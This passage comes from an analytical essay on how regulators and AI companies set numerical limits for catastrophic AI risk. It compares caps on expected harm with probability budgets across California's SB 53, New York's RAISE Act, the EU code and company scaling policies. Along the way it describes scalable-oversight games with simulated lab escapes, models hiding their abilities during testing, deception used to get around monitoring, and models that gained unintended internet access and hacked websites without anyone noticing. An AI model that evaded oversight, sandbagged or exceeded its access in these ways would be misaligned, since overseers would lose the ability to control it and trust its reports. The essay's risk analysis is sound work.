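- If it were both stable and neutral, similar black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

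Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail, so the chance that all three are wrong is much smaller than the chance that any one is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that a figure so low means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is far higher.

Uncertainty can lower an estimate of an ordinary risk as easily as raise it, but if a report claims a chance of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues say their argument doesn't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil, because the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. The weakest part of their case is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and a physicist may reasonably think that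 this chance is minute for a collider.

### What this does to caps near one in 10 million

The chance of AI ending humanity is much harder to call minute. The lowest of the expert forecasts of extinction is about 0.04% a year for all AI worldwide, and the forecast from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was over 1%. If a developer's safety case turned out to be flawed, the risk might be anywhere in that range, or lower for a single company. The table multiplies each figure by the chance of a flaw.

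| Chance that the safety case is flawed | Added yearly risk, if 0.04% when flawed | Added yearly risk, if 1% when flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Every entry is above the cap of 3 in 10 million for loss of control. A developer who calculated a risk of one in a trillion would still fail to show that it met the cap, even if only one in 1,000 safety cases of that quality were wrong. It is easier to show that the risk of an epidemic is within its 0.1% limit. If the safety case has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flawed case means a 1% chance of an epidemic, the possible flaw adds 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. A severity-weighted rule therefore demands the strongest proof for loss of control, even though that threat has the weakest evidence.

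A developer could combine arguments, as the LHC physicists did. Two independent arguments, each with a one in 100 chance of being wrong, would both fail one time in 10,000. If the risk when both fail is 0.04%, the added risk is 4 in 100 million, which is within the cap. But AI safety arguments are rarely independent. A system that hid its abilities during testing would undermine the claim that it is too weak to cause harm, and probably also the claim that it is trustworthy. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because advanced AI systems have not existed in nature for billions of years.

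Difficulty in measuring the probability of extinction doesn't justify a looser cap, because it doesn't make extinction any less bad. The regulator can still use the cap to decide how many independent safeguards to require. It should also ask for the lowest risk that the developer can demonstrate. If that is one in 10,000 a year, allowing deployment means accepting 820,000 expected deaths a year on the available evidence, and the regulator should say so publicly.

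### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who corrected the RHIC argument, has since applied Compton's example to AI. He, Engels and two colleagues defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. They were studying scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games between a supervisor and a stronger opponent, and used the results to estimate how often a chain of supervisors would succeed.

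When the strongest system was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time in the party game Mafia, 10% in a search for hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory.

Engels and colleagues also point out that a risk taken repeatedly adds up. If developers handed oversight to a stronger system every month, with a 1% chance of permanently losing control each time, the chance of having lost it would reach 50% after 69 months. Staying within a limit of 3 in 10 million a year would require a risk below 2.5 in 100 million at each monthly step.

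Tegmark told The Guardian that his calculations put the chance of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90%, and he urged companies to publish their own. The figure is close to the failure rates in three of the four games, but the games are weak evidence for it. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries, and they acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Escape is also not the same as extinction, so a budget would need to assign it a severity. Asking companies for an estimate before they act is still sensible, and it is close to what Kent wanted from physicists.

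### Russell's proposed limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, the figure for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means between about 8 and 82 expected deaths a year.

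Russell's meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit for reactor core damage, which Engels and colleagues give as one in 10,000 a year. But he makes extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, although it would kill 820,000 times as many people as even a meltdown that killed 10,000. Because his meltdown figure is so low, his range for extinction still ends up near the asteroid rate.

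Russell added that AI is between 100,000 and a million times too dangerous to allow. Combined with his limits, those multiples imply a present risk of 0.1%, whereas the company leaders Whitworth mentions put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%. A 10% chance would be 10 million to 100 million times his limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

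Brookhaven could have left its collider switched off. Russell argues in Fortune (2026) that AI companies are in a different position, because a chief executive who stopped alone would lose ground to competitors and be replaced by investors. He wants governments to decide, and in remarks to NDTV he asked them to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which amounts to severity tiers.

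In a January interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. No safety case could show that the risk is zero, because even a proof that a disaster is impossible may contain a mistake. Russell may not mean that developers must demonstrate zero risk. In the same interview, he said a letter he had signed asked only that AI with human-level abilities in every field wait until developers know how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

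## AI laws and company frameworks: a minimum harm with no ranking above it

Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, and none has yet done so for AI. California and New York instead require developers to write their own safety frameworks, and the European Union invites them to do the same. Most of these texts define a catastrophe by a minimum harm, such as 50 casualties, and apply the same rules to everything above it.

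### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that develop "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI models. A risk is catastrophic under the act if it is foreseeable and material, and the model would help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill adds that the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

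- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An engineered epidemic and a loss of control are both on the list, with the same minimum harm. A loss of control that kills 60 people is in the same class as one that kills all 8.2 billion people, although the second kills about 137 million times as many.

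Under the act, loss of control counts as a catastrophe only if it causes the minimum harm. If AI systems permanently took over the running of the world without killing anyone, this would not count unless it also destroyed $1 billion of property. A gradual takeover would probably not count either, because it isn't a single incident. The act partly makes up for this with a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

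Some large harms also fall outside the definition because of how they happen. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists exclusions for publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A faulty software update like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage would probably not qualify if an AI wrote it, because it is none of the three acts the definition lists, although it could count under the 2024 safety case framework.

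HSE also starts its criterion for large accidents at 50 deaths, but it attaches a frequency limit, which California does not. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing the capability thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They may define several tiers of threshold, so a developer can be stricter about worse outcomes but doesn't have to be.

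New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now takes the same approach. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement does not begin until January 2027.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the floor at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The amendments replaced that floor with California's and, more importantly, dropped the bill's ban on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of harm above the floor. That standard was vague, but it would have given a court a way to decide that a developer was accepting too much risk.

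### Europe asks about each risk and about the total

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026).

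The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control has no minimum number of deaths. It means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a takeover that killed nobody would count.

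The company first estimates the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or in words. It then defines "systemic risk tiers" for that risk. These are levels of model capability, not severity, though the company may add estimates of risk to them. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Finally, the company decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If any individual risk or the overall risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead.

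Each company chooses its own acceptance criteria and justifies them in a framework that it gives to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. The code does not specify how to combine the separate risks into a total, and whether the total looks acceptable depends heavily on the method. In the two-threat example, an equal split of the 0.1% budget may look acceptable if the developer adds probabilities, but is unlikely to if it adds expected deaths. Either calculation would satisfy the requirement to judge the total.

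The chapter also includes severity in the estimate for each risk, and companies deciding whether a risk belongs on their list consider, among other features, whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. But the code does not require a lower probability for an irreversible harm than for a recoverable one.

### Three companies, three floors

The companies set a higher minimum harm than California does. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, also defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm.

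Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical minimum for catastrophic risk. It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, Anthropic says that it deliberately uses the plain meaning of the term and deals with definitions like California's, which starts at 51 casualties, in separate documents.

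In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sets thresholds where a model could add to expected harm "at severe scale", but it does not put a figure on "severe".

The minimum harm partly determines which threats a company considers at all. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid that killed 1,000 people could easily count as a catastrophe under California's law. It would fall short of OpenAI's minimum number of deaths, though it might qualify by its financial damage, and it would be far less severe than anything in Anthropic's definition. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out.

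| Text | Smallest harm that counts | How it covers loss of control | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | A model evades control and crosses that floor in one incident | Developer |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Developer |
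| EU code, July 2025 | No number | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Thresholds for AI that improves itself | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number; existential threats are an example | Thresholds for sabotage by AI and for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
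| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe", without a number | Thresholds for automated research and for a model's ability to undermine human control | The company's own governance bodies |

None of the six documents gives a probability limit or ranks an epidemic against a loss of control. The EU code and Anthropic's policy require a judgment on the total risk, but neither explains how to combine the individual risks.

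OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones, so the two levels don't rank harms by severity. A model that could open up a new way of killing 5,000 people would be Critical, while one that could amplify an existing way of killing 5 million would be High. For High models, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

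### Different standards for misuse and for loss of control

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed wording and doesn't treat the two threats equally. For each threshold, it describes what every developer should be able to show and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do.

A model reaches the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use them. The developer should then argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A second threshold covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, who can design such weapons.

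A model reaches one loss-of-control threshold when it has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly sabotage its surroundings, for example by corrupting the training of its successors. At that point, the developer should argue that AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

So misuse is allowed to increase the risk, as long as the increase isn't significant, but AI systems should not commit the worst kind of sabotage at all. The stricter rule for sabotage is right, because losing control would kill far more people than an epidemic. In the two-threat example, if AI raised Righetti's baseline chance of an epidemic by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165% a year, it would add 375 expected deaths a year. The same increase of 0.015 percentage points in the chance of losing control would add 1.23 million.

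The order is reversed in Anthropic's plans for itself. Against known weapons it promises to maintain particular protections:

- filters at least as robust as its original ones
- controls on which trusted users may bypass them
- rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards
- security for the models themselves

For misalignment, the company promises that its regular reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the industry standard for both threats but does not guarantee this for either. Its most specific promises therefore concern the less severe threat, probably because developers know how to filter questions about viruses but have no equivalent tool for a model that hides its intentions.

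A further threshold, for automated research, covers both threats. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The company reasons that such a model could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It also wants very high standards of evidence at that point, because AI systems might be producing, and possibly manipulating, much of the evidence about their own safety.

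### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until this year, Anthropic had a promise that resembled a risk budget with no numerical limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had also committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

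The third version, released on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay development in two main situations:

- It has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
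- All its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and its own are worse.

It can still pause in other circumstances. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the revision for breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. But Anthropic is right that one company's limit doesn't cap the risk to the world. If five developers each used a 0.1% yearly risk budget, the total would be about 0.5%.

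That is a reason to divide one limit among the companies, which only a regulator or an agreement between them could do. It is a poor reason for each company to judge its own risk by comparison with the others', because every developer could then call its addition small and nothing would limit the total risk. Anthropic places some controls on such comparisons. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on a comparison to go ahead, it must analyse its competitors and explain the benefits. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must then approve the risk report.

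### What "low" means in the latest risk report

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the remaining risk from every threat and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August verdicts, like February's, are in words, although Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk".

Anthropic has raised its rating of misalignment risk twice since the February report. In April, after developing a more capable model called Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. The August report, which covers models up to 15 July, rates it "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger, notes that the rating for known biological and chemical weapons also rose, after Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters,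 and that neither rating went above "low".

Anthropic defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks this into three factors:

1. the chance that the misalignment occurs
2. the harm to expect if it does
3. the share of that harm that safeguards would not stop

Anthropic's formula is an expected-harm criterion, like the FAA's limit for rocket launches, but Anthropic rates its three factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Even if each word covered at most a tenfold range, the product could vary by up to a factor of 1,000. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would use it.

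The formula also makes it unclear how the ratings compare. If "low" means low expected harm for both threats, a loss of control in the two-threat example must be 3,280 times less likely than an epidemic to get the same rating. If "low" describes how likely the event is, the same word covers expected harms that differ by a factor of 3,280. These two readings would lead to opposite conclusions about which threat most needs more work.

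In the August report, Anthropic assesses reversible threats from its internal use of AI separately from irreversible ones, such as a model that escapes and operates on its own. This is the closest the report comes to a severity tier. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion for both, that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate the harm, although irreversible harm seems to need a stronger assurance.

The reason for the latest increase is more encouraging. Anthropic's argument, taken at face value, led to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of the argument. Ord and colleagues recommended correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed, and Anthropic did this in words rather than numbers.

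This argument is quite possibly flawed. Much of it relies on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving unnoticed. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's own tests, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. This doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, but it shows that misbehaviour can go unnoticed for a long time without concealment.

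Outside reviewers have checked parts of the August report under varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly lightweight review based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but removed nothing. METR had much more access to private data for the section on automated research.

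### Do capability thresholds avoid the hard estimates?

The main defence of these frameworks is still that tests of a model's abilities are more reliable than estimates of risk. Tests have a real advantage for misuse, because a company can get results before release without having to guess how many people want to start an epidemic.

It is smaller for the thresholds that stand in for loss of control. Anthropic admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". By August, according to rud.is, models scored too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to tell them apart.

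In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two well-informed organisations could therefore agree about the risk and still be unsure whether a model had reached the threshold, which is supposed to be easier to measure than the risk.

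Anthropic has also kept revising the thresholds. It changed the wording for automated research in April and July, and for novel weapons in May. In July it explained that the research threshold had been hard to make measurable. These may all be improvements, but Mowshowitz expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold harmlessly to change the threshold or find a way around it. If so, the company is estimating the risk informally first and adjusting the threshold to match, so its decision again depends on the unreliable estimate.

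A company that sets a capability threshold also implicitly accepts the risk from a model that falls just short of it. In Righetti's second scenario, AI systems without safeguards raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. If a company set its biology threshold just above the abilities of those systems, it could release them without extra safeguards. In the two-threat example, this would add 0.9% × 2.5 million = 22,500 expected deaths a year.

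A company equally tolerant of both threats would set its misalignment threshold where the added chance of losing control is about 2.7 in a million a year. Its actual threshold might instead be where that chance is one in 1,000, which would mean 8.2 million expected deaths a year. Neither the company nor anyone else can tell which is the case, because no developer has published the risk it associates with a model just below either threshold. Such figures would be rough, and the one for misalignment might be little better than a guess, but a company that wrote them down would have to explain any large difference between them.

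## Proposals for numerical AI risk tolerances

Several research groups have proposed that companies or regulators state in numbers how much AI risk they will accept. Most of the proposals measure harm in deaths or dollars, so that a regulator could compare an epidemic with a cyberattack. Loss of control is much harder to measure this way, and each group has handled it differently.

### Equal limits in the same unit

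Koessler and colleagues favour a common unit of harm, which lets a regulator set the same limit for different threats. In the two-threat example, that limit could be 2,500 expected deaths a year for each threat. The worse threat would not need a lower limit, because the unit already accounts for severity.

A single limit can account for threats of unequal severity only if it covers expected harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A regulator who allowed the same rise for an epidemic and for loss of control would be budgeting by probability alone.

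They concede that a company could spread its safety effort consistently without a limit, by estimating every risk in the same unit. But setting a limit commits the company in advance to a maximum level of risk, which will make it harder to argue later that whatever it measures is acceptable.

Several of Koessler and colleagues' choices about what to count would affect the two threats differently. For a danger that exists without AI, they usually prefer to limit the increase that AI causes. In Righetti's second scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, and only that increase would count. Loss of control has no such baseline, so all of its risk counts. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that a 12-month window might suit companies, but note that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. It would also miss most of a gradual loss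 of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems for a decade before finding they can't take them back.

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle how much AI risk to accept, because existing limits vary widely. According to one survey, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

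A regulator could instead weigh risks against benefits. Maritime regulators have done this with a ratio borrowed from aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's potential benefits, such as scientific discoveries. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what chance of an AI catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Weighing risks against benefits could justify a higher limit for a threat people can recover from. It is much harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the growth.

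### Limits that inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues do not want any of these limits alone to determine whether a company may release a model, because risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run more tests.

A strict limit could tempt companies to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to divide a threat pathway into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one, so that no assessor controls the total estimate. This would be hard to do for loss of control because researchers have not agreed on what the steps are.

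Their caution is sensible, but a limit that a company may exceed after a discussion is closer to the Dutch line for hazardous sites than to a budget. The Dutch line requires officials to explain their decisions but leaves those decisions to them.

### A tolerance that links tests to safeguards

Campos and colleagues, at the risk-management group SaferAI, would make the limit binding. They call it a risk tolerance, and prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Because nobody can read that quantity off a model directly, they translate it into two things a developer can measure:

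- a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test
- a key control indicator, such as how often users get past the model's safeguards

A risk model connects the two indicators to the tolerance, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. Given a tolerance and a test score, for example, the developer can work out how strong the safeguards must be. If it can't make them that strong, it must stop development until it can.

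To build the risk model, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts how test scores relate to real-world risk. For example, experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A test made of such tasks would measure real-world risk as well as the model's abilities. They admit that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance.

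The third variable is especially uncertain for loss of control. Once a model passes some level of ability, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it will not cause harm, perhaps from research into its internal workings. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong guarantees of this kind.

### The same tolerance, read two ways

In their fictional example, the developer must keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. This could mean either of two rules:

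- The chance of an event that does at least $500 million of damage must stay below 1% a year. This is a probability-only budget with a severity floor of $500 million.
- Probability times severity must stay below 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year. This is an expected-harm cap.

The two rules give the same result for one kind of cyberattack with a typical cost of $500 million, but different results in the two-threat example. If a regulator counts each death as $10 million of damage, the floor is 50 deaths and the cap is half a death a year. The table shows the highest allowed chance of each threat if it were the only one.

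| Reading of the tolerance | Yearly limit on the epidemic | Yearly limit on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $500 million in damage | 1% | 1% |
| Expected damage, $10 million per death | 2 in 10 million | 6 in 100 billion |
| Expected damage, $5 million per death | 4 in 10 million | 12 in 100 billion |
| Expected damage, $10 million per death, loss of control counted as 100 million deaths | 2 in 10 million | 500 in 100 billion |

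Halving the value assigned to each death doubles both limits. Treating loss of control as disempowerment, equivalent to 100 million deaths, raises its limit 82-fold. Both effects are much smaller than that of the choice of interpretation, which changes the epidemic limit by a factor of 50,000 and the loss-of-control limit by a factor of 164 million.

The choice of reading also affects the result more than the risk estimates do. A developer whose models add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic and carry a 0.04% chance of loss of control, the lowest extinction forecast, has a total risk of 0.94%. It passes the first rule despite about 3.3 million expected deaths a year, but exceeds the second rule's limit by a factor of 6.6 million. Every extinction forecast in the published range would fail the second rule.

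Campos and colleagues invented these figures for cyberattacks, and nobody has proposed them for extinction. But a developer could adopt their wording in good faith and end up with either rule, so a tolerance should specify whether a worse outcome needs a lower probability.

### When severity has no number

When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would describe the harm in words and give a number only for its probability. Their example is a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit would treat an hour without power in one town the same as months without it across a country, since both could count as damage.

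A developer could write a similar rule for permanent loss of control, which is easier to define in words than in deaths, but that definition doesn't determine what the percentage should be. At 10%, the two-threat example would have 820 million expected deaths a year. Anyone who chooses a much lower percentage must have some idea of how bad the outcome is, even if they never write it down.

Their advice on dividing up the tolerance has a similar gap. They suggest that developers consider the expected benefits of each capability, their strategic priorities and the model's intended focus. If the tolerance is a cap on expected harm, it already accounts for severity. But if a share is only the probability assigned to a scenario, it does not, and a developer could give loss of control a larger share because autonomy is good for business.

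### Tiers that start as expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It defines a risk tier as a category based on expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for every system in that category. The tiers might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable".

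In one illustration, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable is a fixed level of expected harm, these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. A difference of that size fits on one chart, but in the two-threat example, loss of control is 3,280 times as bad as an epidemic that is already a catastrophe.

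Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits numerical tiers because insurers, companies and governments have long measured the losses, and because small attacks will probably come before large ones and give some warning. They consider the severity of loss of control hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes outcomes ranging from human extinction to ones that are not catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

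Where numerical thresholds are unworkable, Caputo and colleagues would define risk tiers by scenario, with the full scenario marking the top tier and partial versions marking the lower ones. Where scenarios are also unworkable, they would use tests of a model's capabilities.

Scenario tiers have one advantage for loss of control, because an evaluator can recognise a partial loss of control without estimating any probability. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a case, and it would probably have moved the system up a tier regardless of anyone's estimate of the chance of a takeover.

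The top tier is harder to apply. If a system reaches it only after the whole scenario has happened, then in the case of a permanent loss of control, the classification comes too late for anyone to act on it. The tier is useful only if it covers systems that could plausibly cause the scenario, and identifying them still requires judging likelihood.

### One threat in numbers, the other in words

When the two methods are mixed, the risks no longer share a common scale. Suppose a regulator sets a cap of 2,500 expected deaths a year, and a developer puts the chance of the epidemic at 0.06%, or 1,500 expected deaths. The developer places loss of control in the second-lowest scenario tier. A 1.2 in 10 million chance of losing control would use up the remaining 1,000 expected deaths, and the regulator can't tell from the tier whether the chance is above or below that figure.

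If the regulator adds up only the numerical estimates, the worst threat, loss of control, counts as zero because it has a tier instead of a number. If the regulator converts the tier into a probability, it brings back the estimate that the scenario was supposed to replace. It could also test each threat separately, though the threats would then no longer share a budget. Separate tests are the most defensible option because the regulator doesn't have to claim to know the total risk. But they remove the developer's incentive to estimate the risk of losing control, since any plausible number might look far worse than a tier.

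*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates cyber risk by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm per success. For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it estimates $67.9 billion of extra expected harm a year. It compares this with a reference level of $1 billion, borrowed from California's law, and concludes that only about 1.5% of the exposure created by public access would be tolerable.

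For biological attacks, the proposal measures harm in casualties instead of dollars and gives no total because there is too little evidence. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, it replaces expected harm with a test of whether a model has broken the trend in the rate of AI progress. The proposal therefore gives a dollar figure for only one of the three threats and has no common measure for all three.

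The cyber figure also shows that small harms can outweigh a catastrophic risk when they do fit the scale. About 73% of the figure comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. At $10 million per death, the whole figure equals 6,790 deaths a year, compared with 2,500 for a 0.1% chance of the epidemic. Even if better defences prevented three quarters of the ordinary cybercrime, the remaining total of $30.7 billion would outweigh the epidemic. Most of the inputs are assumptions, and the estimate of global cybercrime behind them is uncertain by a factor of ten. But without a severity floor, fraud could easily take up more of a shared expected-harm budget than pandemics.

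### What 2026 work says about acceptance criteria

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It says that phrases companies use in their thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", point to the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to quantify AI risk. The first multiplies how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a successful attempt does. The second, a Bayesian network, maps how factors such as attackers' skills and defenders' safeguards affect one another, and estimates the chance that a threat crosses a set limit.

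Murray and colleagues hope their method will also cover loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. The method starts by counting attackers and their attempts. For loss of control, that would mean counting AI systems and how often each tries to escape, but Clymer and colleagues have explained why it is a mistake to treat those attempts as independent. The method also compares risk with and without AI, which doesn't help with a threat that wouldn't exist without AI. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the risk.

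Combining estimates is also difficult. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten uncertain inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models assume the inputs are independent. For a shared budget, the important correlations may be between threats. A flaw that lets a user switch off an AI model's safeguards, for example, could make both an epidemic and a loss of control more likely.

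Ziosi and colleagues look at how other fields combine risks. Under one principle, "globally at least equivalent", an organisation may take on a new risk if it achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. In the two-threat example, whether a reduction is equal depends on the unit. If the unit is probability, a developer could offset an extra one in a million chance of losing control by cutting the chance of the epidemic by one in a million. If the unit is deaths, it would have to cut the chance of the epidemic by 0.328 percentage points, which is impossible because that is more than three times the 0.1% budget.

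They also warn about companies that measure only the risk a new model adds to a baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Ten releases that each add a 0.05% yearly chance of catastrophe would each meet a 0.1% limit on added risk, but together they would add 0.5%, five times the limit.

### A separate rule for loss of control

Some researchers would take the worst outcomes out of the common scale. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that most activities become acceptable once they are reliable enough, but that existential risks can't be tolerated even once. In its formula, risk grows without limit as people's ability to cope with a disaster falls to zero. The formula explains why existential risks need special treatment, but, like the infinite severity Feakins and colleagues describe, it doesn't help a regulator compare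 probabilities.

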